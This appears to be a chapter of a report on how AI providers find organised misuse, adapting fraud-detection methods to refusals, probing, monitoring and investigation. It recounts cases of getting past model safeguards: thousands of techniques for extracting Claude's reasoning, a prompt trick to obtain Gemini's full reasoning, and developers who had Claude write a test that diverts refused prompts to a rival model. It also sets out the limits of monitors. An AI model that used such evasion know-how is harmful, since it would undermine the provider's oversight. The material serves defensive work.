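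Missing labels can outnumber known ones. In *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a fraud detector at eBay on payments from February 2026. About 2.06 million payments had gone through and later received a label, while 3.91 million had been stopped and would never receive one.

In reject inference, lenders estimate the missing outcomes for rejected applicants and train the model on the estimates. The crudest method labels every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Another trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to score the rejected ones, and labels those above a chosen score as defaulters. Parcelling divides rejected applicants into bands by score and assumes a default rate for each band, usually higher than the rate among accepted applicants with similar scores.

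Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could check such methods against real outcomes because the lender Monedo had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the applicants Monedo had accepted normally. The rejected applicants were clearly riskier, but not all were bad risks. Monedo normally accepted 20–40% of applicants, so if everyone it rejected had been a bad risk, at least 76% of the randomly approved borrowers would have fallen behind.

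The study measured models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen bad loan a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 0.5. A model that ignored rejected applicants scored 0.798, and one that treated them all as defaulters scored 0.668, the worst result of the ten methods. The best method, which Kozodoi and colleagues designed, reached 0.817. It labels only the rejected applicants whose outcomes it can predict with confidence, and stops adding them when the model no longer improves.

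For an AI provider, the equivalent of the worst method would be to treat every refused user as malicious. Ignoring refusals altogether might well produce a better ranking.

Even the best method improved the model only modestly. Kozodoi and colleagues put the gain at about $29 per loan from using estimated outcomes to evaluate a model and $3 from using them to train it, assuming an average loan of $375. A model tested only on accepted applicants looks better than it is, and a lender that relies on that test will approve too many loans.

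A deeper objection is that the data may not contain the information that reject inference tries to recover. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examined 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The bank had declined the applicants it considered most likely to default. Very different assumptions about how much riskier they really were would fit the 4,000 known outcomes equally well.

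Recent payment studies are more encouraging, within limits. *SR-Fraud* (2026) compared estimated labels for blocked payments with the true labels. Both led the system to release the same family of blocked payments. Recall rose by 12.3 percentage points with the estimated labels and by 15.0 with the true ones. *SR-Fraud* cautions that this agreement does not establish the true label of any single blocked payment. Estimated labels may therefore help a provider set a general policy, but they are not evidence against a particular user.

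At eBay, Qu and colleagues had a language model write the rule for learning from stopped payments. The language model was given 14 pieces of information about each payment and relied mainly on the newest fraud model's score and the type of buyer. The resulting detector had a precision of 55.2% at 80% recall, measured in dollars, compared with 50.4% for a detector trained only on labelled payments. At 90% recall, however, the detector trained only on labelled payments did better in three of the four months. Stopped payments have no labels, so the test could not show whether the system had judged them correctly. If the newest fraud model misses some kinds of fraud, a detector that learns from its scores will probably miss them too.

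### What random review can add

Monedo could check its methods because it had lent money at random. An AI provider cannot run the same kind of test by answering random requests for help with a dangerous pathogen, but it can have investigators examine a random selection of accounts that would otherwise go unreviewed and record their conclusions as labels. Some labels will be wrong, because an investigator who reads a refused request carefully may still misjudge what the user wanted.

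A simple random sample of the million accounts with a refusal would waste much of the investigators' time. If they read 1,000, they would find 0.8 campaign accounts on average, with a 45% chance of finding none. They will usually learn more by sampling accounts ranked just below the main list. Suppose they read a random 200 of the next 5,000 accounts after the 500 on that list, and four belong to campaigns. That suggests about 100 missed campaign accounts among the 5,000, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 250. A smaller sample from the remaining accounts is still worthwhile, because the ranking may place a whole kind of campaign too low.

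Managers may resent spending even this much time on accounts that look innocent. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues say that card-fraud investigators would ignore requests to check payments chosen only because the answers would be informative, since each check leaves a riskier payment unexamined.

Deng examined how many random checks a fraud team needs before it can trust automatic decisions. Too few checks delay automation because evidence accumulates slowly, and too many take up the time automation was supposed to save. In tests on three sets of financial data, the system automated 67% to 84% of decisions, but analysts still had to review 24% to 46% of cases. The two percentages can add up to more than 100% because analysts also checked some automated decisions.

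Those results assumed that risk did not change over time. Deng proves that no system can guarantee its current error rate without some assumption about labels that have not arrived, because any set of past observations is consistent with all of today's automatic decisions being right or all of them being wrong. Deng's solution is to choose in advance how fast the error rate might rise. Suppose random checks show that at most 3% of automatic restrictions were mistaken, and the provider assumes that this figure could rise by up to 0.05 percentage points a day. If the checks are 30 days old on average, the current rate could be as high as 4.5%, which is within a limit of 5%. At 60 days it could be 6%, and the decisions should go back to people.

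### Late labels and changing behaviour

Fraud labels take time to arrive even when victims complain. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), one real system blocked 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

Card companies usually count a payment as genuine if nobody disputes it within a fixed period. This is reasonable for them because most cardholders eventually notice missing money. An AI provider that counted every account without a complaint as innocent would mislabel many campaign accounts, since these may never draw a complaint.

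The Grab case with stolen credit cards shows how misleading incomplete labels can be. Only 17% of the accounts He and Loh flagged were on a list from the police. They then examined flagged accounts that were not on the list and estimated that at least 87% of all the flagged accounts were fraudulent. Anyone who judged the method by the police list alone would have wrongly rejected it. A provider should therefore label a newly flagged cluster "unknown" until somebody has investigated it.

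By the time labels arrive, fraudsters may also have changed their behavior. At eBay, the existing system's precision at 80% recall fell from 61% in April 2026 to 19% in May. Qu and colleagues attribute such swings to changes in the mix of fraud. A provider that tested its ranking only in April would have greatly underestimated the share of false leads in May.

Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained two models to deal with delay and change. One learned from investigators' recent verdicts, which are few but up to date, and the other from the much larger set of older payments whose labels had arrived. They ranked payments by the average of the two models' probabilities. When they joined payments from different months to create a sudden change, the combined model lost 7.7% of its precision among the top cards, while the model trained only on older labels lost 12.5%. An AI provider could similarly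 combine recent investigations with older cases confirmed by outside evidence, although it would have many fewer of both.

### Finding only what past cases resemble

A ranking system trained on past investigations can keep finding the same kind of campaign and miss others. Suppose a provider's first confirmed campaigns all produced political comments in English from new accounts. The system learns to rank such accounts highly, investigators review them and confirm more campaigns of the same kind, and the next version ranks them higher still. A campaign in Amharic that runs through five old accounts never reaches the top of the list, so nobody investigates it and the system gets no example to learn from. Precision still looks excellent because it counts only the leads that were investigated.

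Dal Pozzolo and colleagues observed part of this effect. A model trained only on investigators' verdicts was good at picking the most suspicious cards but by far the worst at ranking payments as a whole. Its training data included few ordinary payments, because investigators check only cards that already look suspicious.

The usual statistical correction gives more weight to cases that were unlikely to be selected, so that they represent similar cases nobody checked. Here it lowered precision, because the payments most likely to be fraudulent were also the most likely to be selected, and the correction reduced the influence of the clearest frauds. The same correction worked when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500. A provider that has reviewed some randomly selected cases can therefore correct its ranking this way, which may not be possible if it has reviewed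 only suspicious ones.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* mentions a related finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that when lenders repeatedly retrain a model on estimated labels, its accuracy can rise while its recall collapses. Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, is a poor measure of how well a system detects anything rare. In the example with 50 million accounts, a system that never flagged anybody would be 99.996% accurate.

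Campaigns discovered through outside tips can also reveal the loop. If their accounts were consistently near the bottom of the provider's ranking before the tip, the ranking is missing that kind of campaign, however many others it finds.

### Where card fraud is a poor guide

Card fraud victims can spot charges on their bank statements and report them. The bank knows how much money is missing, and an investigator who is unsure about a payment can call the cardholder. An AI provider can't reliably confirm a suspected influence operation by asking the user. The people the operation deceives usually don't know it exists, let alone which model wrote the text.

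Some kinds of misuse resemble card fraud more than others. Scam victims do complain, and companies sometimes discover intrusions into their networks. But they tend to complain to a bank, the police or a messaging service, and connecting the crime with an account at an AI company may take a long investigation. Influence operations and surveillance resemble card fraud much less, because they may never lead to a complaint.

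Without complaints, a provider cannot count the campaigns it has missed. The 20% recall in the first example can be calculated only because the example sets the number of campaign accounts at 2,000, a figure no real provider knows. A bank can estimate total fraud from disputed payments, but an AI provider has to rely on random review and outside tips, which both leave a wide margin of error.

The harm from a missed case is also much harder to estimate. Qu and colleagues could weight each mistake by the value of the payment, but nobody has a comparable figure for a thousand fake comments about an election. B in the formula for setting thresholds therefore has to be a judgement, and people at the same company might reasonably choose values that differ by a factor of a hundred.

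He and Loh's method also benefits from fraud proceeds converging on a few recipients, a signal that AI providers often lack. They argue that organised fraudsters who operate cheaply and on a large scale cannot also spread their proceeds across many recipients. Each dishonest driver or merchant is expensive to recruit, so the fraudsters reuse a few of them, who receive the money from thousands of accounts. Influence operations do not have to extract money from the model's provider. Their posts share a target or message, but mostly appear on other companies' platforms. The nearest equivalent in the provider's own data may be a shared template or reseller, which innocent users also use.

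The fraud studies are therefore more useful for deciding how to organise the work than for setting thresholds. Both fields face much the same difficulties from limited time, rare cases and missing labels, but 94% precision at Grab is no reason to expect similar precision from refusals.

### What distinguishes the most serious actors

Because misuse has no dollar value, a provider needs another measure of seriousness. Anthropic developed one for cyberattacks, which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*. They analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and classified the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact.

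The score is the sum of these components. If it were their product, a zero in any one would make the whole score zero. For instance, an inexperienced user who accidentally produced a working computer worm would score zero for lack of harmful intent.

The most common activities did little to distinguish serious actors from the rest. Of the 832 accounts, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, and hiding malicious activity from defenders was about as common among low-risk actors as among high-risk ones. The strongest marker was lateral movement, which means using one compromised computer to reach others on the same network. Only 54 accounts had used Claude for it, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of the difference may come from how the score is calculated, since it includes how much the model contributed to the harm.

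Technical skill was a weak marker. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The number of different techniques an actor used was about as weak, at 0.27. Whether an actor used the chat app, the API or a coding tool made no measurable difference.

The actor Anthropic calls GTG-1002, which ran a cyber-espionage campaign, received the highest score, 100 out of 100. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16 per account, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack on its own, choosing each step based on what it had already found. A ranking based on the number of suspicious requests, or on how advanced they looked, could easily have placed GTG-1002 among dozens of less dangerous accounts.

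These results can help a provider decide which likely attackers to investigate first, but they cannot show which users are attackers. Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts, so the analysis has no innocent accounts to compare them with. Companies hire security testers to break into their networks, and those testers also practise lateral movement. If testers greatly outnumber attackers, most accounts that ask about lateral movement will be innocent, as were most accounts with a refusal in the first example. The 832 accounts are also not a random sample of attackers, because Anthropic chose those with enough detail to classify. That probably left out many accounts whose requests Claude had refused from the start.

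The provider should therefore estimate separately how likely a lead is to be real and how much harm it would involve, then rank leads by the product. Suppose one cluster has an 80% chance of being a spam operation, with a harm of 1, and another has a 5% chance of being an attack on a hospital, with a harm of 100. The expected harm is 0.8 for the first and 5 for the second, so investigators should read the second one first, even though it will usually turn out to be innocent.

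The seriousness of cases can change as quickly as the other signals. Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They think better detection may explain part of the rise. A team that investigated only those accounts would have had 56 cases per hundred banned accounts instead of 33. With the same number of investigators, it would have had to raise the threshold or leave some cases unread.

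## Recognising systematic probing of a model

A campaign may begin with capability probing, which is systematic testing of whether a model is good enough for the job or whether its safeguards will let the requests through. An organised actor has reason to check both before paying for thousands of accounts. A provider that recognises probing early can investigate before the main effort begins, but academics, customers and hired security testers send very similar requests.

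### What an organised actor wants to find out

Someone testing what a model can do might send a few hundred programming problems and grade the answers, or compare how natural five models' comments sound in Amharic. The results show which model to use and how much the larger effort will cost. Most of these requests are harmless, so models refuse few of them.

Someone testing a model's safeguards sends requests that the model will probably refuse and keeps changing them until one gets through. Refusals are therefore much better evidence of safeguard testing than of testing what the model can do. It makes sense to test safeguards on a small scale first, because a handful of accounts can find a form of request that works, while a program that sends 100,000 requests in a form the model refuses produces nothing useful and may expose every account involved.

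An actor testing whether a model has a dangerous ability must also find a way to get the model to comply. For example, the actor can't learn whether a model writes working malware without first getting it to try.

### How criminals test stolen cards

Payment companies have long dealt with a similar problem. A criminal who buys a list of stolen card numbers doesn't know which cards still work, because banks have cancelled some and others have expired. *Protect yourself from card testing*, a guide by the payment company Stripe for its business customers, explains that criminals run programs to try each card. The program makes a small payment or saves the card on a shop's website. Saving a card usually leaves nothing on the owner's statement. The criminals then spend money with the working cards or sell them.

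Visa's *Anti-Enumeration and Account Testing Best Practices for Merchants* (2023) also describes enumeration, in which a program tries combinations of card number, expiry date and security code until a payment succeeds. Enumeration is closer to safeguard testing, since the tester keeps varying a guess.

Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. According to Clover's *Protect Ecommerce merchants from card testing fraud*, a criminal may learn from a decline message that the billing address did not match. Likewise, a model's explanation of its refusal helps honest users rephrase their requests, but it is just as useful to someone trying to get around the safeguard.

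The table compares the main warning signs in card payments with their nearest equivalents for a language model.

| Measure | Sign of card testing | Equivalent for a model | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | Many cards tried within minutes | Many requests on a sensitive subject within minutes | Well for one account, poorly if the tester uses many |
| Decline rate | A jump in failed payments | A jump in refusals | Well, after allowing for model updates and retries |
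| Shared origin | Many cards used from one device, email or network address | Many accounts with the same device, payment card or template | Well, except where resellers create false links |
| Size | Payments under $10 | None | Poorly, because a short request can be as dangerous as a long one |

The reason a payment is declined matters as well as the number of declines. The documentation for tiger_stripe, a programming library for Stripe's services, describes a count of a merchant's payments that failed in the past hour because the card number did not exist. Honest customers often have too little money in their account, but they seldom enter a series of non-existent card numbers. Similarly, an AI provider should count refusals separately for each policy category, because honest users are refused far more often under some categories than others.

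A count of probing attempts should include the successful ones. For card testing at a merchant, Visa (2025) set monthly thresholds of 20% of all authorisation requests and 300,000 transactions, and both figures include approved payments. For an AI provider, the equivalent of an approved payment is an answered request, which is the result the tester wanted.

No single measure is reliable. Stripe warns that filters based only on network addresses usually fail, and that a business retrying its own customers' failed payments can look like a card tester. Visa sees payments at many merchants, and its *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) argues that this reveals coordinated attacks no single institution could identify. An AI provider can compare all its own accounts but can't see what the same actor is testing on a competitor's model.

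Payment companies report good results from combining several measures. In 2022, when Stripe was blocking more than 20 million card-testing attempts on the worst days, it added dozens of rate limits and trained a model specifically to detect card testing. Card networks don't label payments as card testing, so Stripe had to develop its own way of labelling past payments. Stripe says the changes halved the number of successful attacks and did not block a larger share of legitimate payments. Visa (2026) reported that enumeration rose 35% in a year while the resulting fraud losses fell 21.4%. Both companies are describing their own products, but their figures suggest that detection can reduce the damage even as attempts increase.

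The thresholds used to detect card testing would produce many more false alarms at an AI company. Hardly anyone has a good reason to try thousands of strangers' cards, but sending thousands of test prompts to a model is ordinary work.

### Signs that a provider can measure

One sign of probing is a large number of variants of the same request. A provider can group requests by meaning and count the different wordings in each group, leaving out automatic retries. An honest user might reword a refused request two or three times, but two hundred versions suggest that someone is searching for a wording the model will answer.

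A high refusal rate is another sign of probing if the provider measures it over a short period. Refusals become rare once the tester finds a version of the request that works, so a monthly average may hide the probing.

Tests also tend to cover categories evenly, because the tester is working through a list. Mariaccia and colleagues, for example, used the same number of harmful prompts in every category. One way to measure evenness is to divide H = −Σ p ln p by ln k, where p is the share of requests in each category and k is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every request falls in one category and 1 if all categories have equal shares.

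Timing can reveal that a program is sending the requests. The standard deviation of the gaps between requests, divided by their mean, is close to 0 when the gaps are nearly identical. It is often above 1 for a person who types in bursts with long breaks between them. But most API requests come from programs, so regular timing is weak evidence of their purpose.

A sudden rise in volume after a success is probably the most useful sign, because an ordinary test has a planned end. The provider needs to check quickly whether later requests reuse the version that worked. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A rise alone is weak evidence, though, because honest developers also rush to try new models.

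The requests may become less varied at the same time. Anthropic describes large-scale extraction as many repetitive prompts concentrated on a few valuable abilities. A group of accounts that first covers many categories and then sends thousands of requests in one may have finished testing the model and started collecting its outputs.

### A curious user, a benchmark and an organised test

Suppose a provider sorts sensitive requests into ten categories and compares three invented cases.

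| | Curious user | Benchmark run | Organised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| Requests | 30 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Distinct aims | 10 | 1,000 | 6 |
| Average wordings per aim | 3 | 1 | 200 |
| Refused | 18 (60%) | 500 (50%) | 1,140 (95%) |
| Requests by category | 24, 3 and 3 | 100 in each of ten | 200 in each of six |
| Evenness | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Timing | Irregular, over one evening | One every two seconds | One every two seconds, with the accounts taking turns |
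| Next two days | Nothing | Nothing | 30,000 requests using four wordings that worked |

The number of wordings tried for each aim and the later rise in volume distinguish the organised test from the curious user and the benchmark. Ranking by refusal rate would put the curious user above the benchmark, and ranking by evenness would put the benchmark above the organised test.

Each account in the organised test sent only 30 requests, the same number as the curious user, so the provider can see the pattern only after linking the accounts.

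If the model refuses 10% of the 30,000 later requests, it will have refused 4,140 of 31,200 over the whole period, or 13%. A provider that looked only at the overall refusal rate would rank this group well below the curious user.

The benchmark was easy to recognise because it contained each question only once. A benchmark designed to test safeguards may contain hundreds of disguised versions of the same request and look almost identical to the organised test. It may be possible to tell them apart only afterwards, when the researcher writes up the successful prompts and the organised actor starts using them.

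### Two documented cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an unnamed AI lab that tested safeguards before a larger distillation campaign. The lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning, which other developers can use to train their own models. Anthropic's systems rejected the vast majority, but some succeeded, and the lab then used those techniques in the campaign.

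The test must have produced thousands of refusals, apparently far more than any influence operation in the public reports. It is unclear whether the refusals served as an early warning, because Anthropic does not state how long the lab waited before scaling up or whether anyone noticed the test while it was running.

A high refusal rate gives little protection against this sort of search. If Anthropic had rejected 99% of the requests, about 120 techniques would still have worked, and the lab could have built its campaign on the best of them. Anthropic could have made the best use of the refusals by identifying the test from them, finding the requests that succeeded, and blocking those techniques before the lab could use them widely. Visa (2025) describes a similar approach to card testing, in which it identifies cards that criminals have tested and alerts the banks before anyone spends the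 money.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of the test, but US agencies have also made the wider accusation. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory that September. The agencies may have relied partly on evidence from the American AI companies.

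Google Threat Intelligence Group described a related case in February 2026. Google's Gemini models normally show users a summary of their reasoning. Someone sent more than 100,000 prompts to try to obtain the full version, instructing the model to reason in the same language as the user's request. Because the prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, Google concluded that the actor wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google recognised the attack in real time and says it protected the reasoning.

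This case offers less support for using refusals as leads. Google does not say that Gemini refused the prompts, and some of its defences instead make the answers less useful for training another model. The instruction looks harmless on its own, since a French speaker might well want to read the reasoning in French. The sign of extraction was that the same instruction appeared with an enormous range of questions.

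Google found that attempts to extract its models' abilities came from private companies and researchers around the world. It saw no direct attacks on its most advanced models in 2025 from the state-backed hackers and influence operators it tracks. A provider therefore can't assume that a real company or researcher has permission. It also can't treat distillation itself as misuse, because Google sells a service for distilling models with its approval.

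### Why harmless tests set off alarms

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) measured how easily a provider could confuse a benchmark with a campaign. It examined what a provider can learn from requests alone when payment cards, devices and network addresses do not link the accounts. Khilar inserted simulated campaigns of 50 accounts into real chat logs. Each week, a monitor looked for groups of accounts whose request topics differed from normal traffic in similar ways, and compared the most unusual group with those from earlier weeks.

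In a final test on 17 weeks that Khilar had not used to design the monitors, three versions caught campaigns based on a public set of maths questions in 86% to 100% of weeks. They raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without a campaign. Monitors that checked one account at a time had caught almost nothing in earlier tests.

When Khilar simulated harmless teams running a maths benchmark from three or ten accounts, one version of the monitor raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of the development weeks, about as often as it did for a real campaign. The monitor detects accounts moving to an unusual subject together, whatever their reason.

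Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem. Khilar shows that if harmless groups behave exactly like a campaign in a share π of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it can detect at most α/π of such campaigns. For example, if such harmless groups appear in 20% of weeks and the provider allows false alarms in 1%, it can catch at most 5% of the campaigns. To catch more, it needs information that distinguishes campaigns from harmless groups, such as who is running the test and what they do with the results.

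The monitors also had an easier task than a real provider would have. Campaign accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in most tests, and Khilar found no usable monitor when their share was 2.5% or less. A more promising use is to extend a cluster the provider has already partly identified. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, one method recovered at least 96% of all the campaign's accounts, although the test assumed the provider knew the campaign's size.

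*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) found a smaller benefit in simulated cyberattacks split across accounts. A monitor that compared sessions caught 65.8% of the misuse, against 55% for the best monitor that judged each session separately, when both raised false alarms on 1.47% of harmless traffic. It also caught attacks earlier. Its advantage shrank as ordinary traffic increased, which again suggests caution about applying the results to a service with millions of users.

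### Telling legitimate testers apart

Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. Academics compare models' refusals, and customers check before launching a chatbot whether it will embarrass them. All of them may use a program to send hundreds of harmful-looking requests.

The simplest remedy is for testers to register with the provider in advance, stating which accounts will run the test, when, on which subjects and for whom. Suppose 40 clusters show signs of probing in a month, of which 30 are legitimate tests and 10 are organised misuse. If 24 of the legitimate tests are registered, investigators have only 16 clusters to review, and precision rises from 25% to 63% without any improvement in the detection system.

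A provider can also compare requests with public benchmarks to recognise tests that nobody registered. A match makes an innocent explanation more likely but does not prove it, because someone collecting answers to train a rival model may use the same public questions.

Under a trusted-access programme, the provider checks who a user is and then relaxes some safeguards for their work. Anthropic favours such programmes for advanced biology after finding researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins. The work could have led to painkillers or weapons, and a classifier could not tell which the researchers intended. Verified researchers would also trigger fewer refusals, so there would be fewer innocent refusals among the leads to investigate.

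The provider can't rely on what users say about themselves. APT31, a Chinese state-backed group, told Gemini it was a security researcher trying out a new tool while asking about attacks on specific American targets. Even a real record of security work doesn't prove that a user is harmless. Anthropic investigated a criminal who had broken into and extorted two companies, and who claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them.

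Criminals also try to misuse real testers' access. One Russian-speaking actor tricked an AI vendor's automated evaluation system into revealing its access keys for several providers' models. The actor then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model. Registration should therefore cover only the declared test. If an account registered for biology questions in March starts writing phishing emails in May, the provider should consider whether somebody has stolen its key.

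When a possible test is not registered, the provider can ask the apparent tester about it. It should use contact details that the tester's organisation publishes, since an impostor would control the email address on the account. A legitimate tester can usually name the benchmark, explain the timing and provide a copy of the prompts, all of which the provider can compare with its records. However, contacting a real attacker reveals the investigation.

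Khilar tested a technical alternative to conversation, in which the provider slows a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checks whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this detected every campaign that moved its work, but also flagged 82% to 98% of harmless teams whose software switched accounts automatically. The test took twelve weeks, so an email would usually be quicker.

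Stricter checks can also burden honest people. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited these routes most often. A student without an institutional email address may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than a criminal with stolen documents.

A wrongful ban can set a researcher back by months, especially if the provider has since withdrawn the model version under study. A customer that runs its safety tests from the same organisation account as its public chatbot could lose both. The provider loses the tester's reports of flaws, and the public loses independent evidence about the safeguards, such as SecureBio's test of Astra. Other researchers may respond by using throwaway accounts or resellers, which would make their tests look even more like an organised actor's. A temporary limit on the number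 of requests does much less damage than a ban and gives the provider time to find out who is running the test.

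## Investigating a cluster, acting on it and sharing the findings

A cluster near the top of the ranking is worth investigating, but its rank does not show why its accounts behave alike. The investigator has to work out why while reading as little as possible of what users wrote. The provider then has to choose a response it could still defend if the investigator's conclusion turned out to be wrong.

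### Testing rival explanations

Suppose the twelve invented accounts that asked for comments about a planned harbour were each refused, then removed the resident's name and got a comment. Before opening any conversation, the investigator lists possible explanations for the shared template. One person may be posing as twelve residents, students may be working from a course handout, or a residents' group may be drafting comments for members who have agreed to sign them. An investigator who starts with the conversations can easily settle on the most alarming explanation and then interpret everything as support for it.

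Next, the investigator looks for the least intrusive data that can tell the explanations apart. Account data, such as sign-up times, comes first because checking it doesn't require reading anything a user wrote. If that is not enough, the investigator can move on to machine-written summaries, then the refused requests, and only then whole conversations. Public sources are also worth checking early. In this case, a program could search the planning authority's website for the comments the model wrote, and the investigator would read only the matches.

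Two such checks might change the investigator's estimates as follows.

| | One covert operator | Students | Residents' group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that all twelve accounts would sign up in one night and never be active at the same time | 50% | 5% | 10% |
| Estimate after checking account data | 77% | 13% | 10% |
| Chance that the comments would appear on the website under residents' names | 60% | 1% | 60% |
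| Estimate after checking the website | 88% | 0.2% | 12% |

The investigator updates the estimate for each explanation by multiplying it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then dividing by the sum of the three products. For the covert operator, the first check gives 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. The three products add up to 0.195, so the new estimate is 77%. The chances are judgements that another investigator might make differently, but writing them down shows where the two disagree.

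The website almost rules out the students. It doesn't help distinguish the operator from the residents' group, since both would publish comments under residents' names. Reading more conversations might not help either, because both would ask the model for much the same text. They differ in whether the residents agreed, and the provider has no record of that. The provider could tell the planning authority which published comments look doubtful, without revealing who used the model or what they typed, and suggest that the authority check with a few of the residents. If several of them had never seen the comments published under their names, the estimated probability of a covert operator would rise above 99%.

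The investigator should state separately how confident they are that one actor runs the accounts, that the actor is breaking the rules, and that the actor is a particular person or organisation. A provider can often act without identifying the actor. Anthropic banned an account in China that had used Claude to draft specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon, although it could not attribute the work to a specific organisation.

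A provider should also be more confident that a cluster is a campaign than that any one account in it is taking part. Suppose a cluster has a 95% chance of being a campaign and, if it is one, each account has a 90% chance of taking part. The chance that any one account is taking part in a campaign is then about 86%. A provider that bans accounts only when this chance is above 90% would have to review them individually first.

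A second reviewer should see the evidence before learning the first investigator's conclusion, because two people who read the same alarming summary will probably make the same mistake. The second reviewer should also try to make the best case for an innocent explanation. Both steps matter most when the suspicion depends on a user's nationality or employer.

Finally, the investigator records the decision, the evidence, the level of confidence and what would change it. The US Treasury's financial crimes bureau and four banking regulators told banks that they don't have to document a decision not to report a customer, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to (FinCEN, 2025). An AI provider has more reason to write one every time, because its ranking system learns from closed cases as well as confirmed ones.

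### The blocked grant application

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the clearest published case of an investigation that began with a block. In May 2026, one of the company's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have contributed to vaccines, but it could also have made a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

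As far as Anthropic could tell, the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, so a provider concerned only with harmful answers could have closed the case. Anthropic investigated because of the combination of subject and institution.

Its investigators found that the request would normally have gone through a covert platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The scientists worked in countries where Anthropic's services are not available, so the platform sent their traffic through computers in the United States. It also used a zero data retention service to hide what they wrote.

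The platform's developers hid their own work less well. They used Claude through resellers and accounts with made-up identities, outside the zero data retention service. They referred to academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks, and they built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Fallbacks are normal engineering, and Anthropic offers one itself, but this one was suspicious because the same developers were also evading regional restrictions.

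When the investigation ended in May, Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. It also shared its findings with the affected AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

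Anthropic gained more evidence when the operator returned. The developers had added a test that ran the platform on prompts Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. If the test worked as intended, the platform's most worrying requests would no longer leave refusals in Anthropic's records. Claude also helped edit the scientists' research outputs, and Anthropic inferred from these that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

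Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It could ban the accounts without determining the scientists' intent because the platform was evading Anthropic's access controls. It withheld the names of people, institutions and countries because naming them could expose them to harm.

The case is good evidence that a blocked request can be worth investigating even when the block fully succeeded. One such request led investigators to a platform that was hiding most of its traffic. But Anthropic does not say how many other blocked applications its staff examined and found to be ordinary science, so the case doesn't show how often such an investigation finds misuse.

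### Choosing a response

A provider has several options between doing nothing and banning everybody in a cluster.

| Response | Speed | Evidence needed | Harm if the suspicion is wrong | What a real actor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Immediate | A credible lead | Staff read an innocent person's data | Nothing |
| Warn | Immediate | One clear breach of the rules | Annoyance, and perhaps some abandoned work | The provider has noticed the account |
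| Restrict: lower limits or stricter safeguards | Minutes | Moderate suspicion | Slower work and more refusals | Something has changed, though perhaps not why |
| Require an identity check | Days | Moderate suspicion, and a reason why identity matters | Loss of access for people who lack documents or need anonymity | The provider doubts the account |
| Ban one account | Minutes | Strong evidence about that account | Loss of access and unfinished work | That account is no longer safe to use |
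| Ban the cluster | Days or weeks to prepare, minutes to carry out | Strong evidence about the campaign and each account | Many people lose access at once | Which accounts the provider linked, and which it missed |

A warning works best for people who did not know the rule. An organised actor who receives one will probably move to another account. Restrictions are often the best choice when investigators are unsure, because the provider can lift them within minutes. Identity checks are useful when the result would change the decision, for example if a user claims to work at a hospital. They are less useful against someone with stolen documents.

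Sometimes the account holder is a victim. In one group of cases, attackers apparently affiliated with the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In such cases, the provider should cancel the key and tell the customer, who may not know about the theft. Banning the account would punish the victim and leave the intrusion undiscovered.

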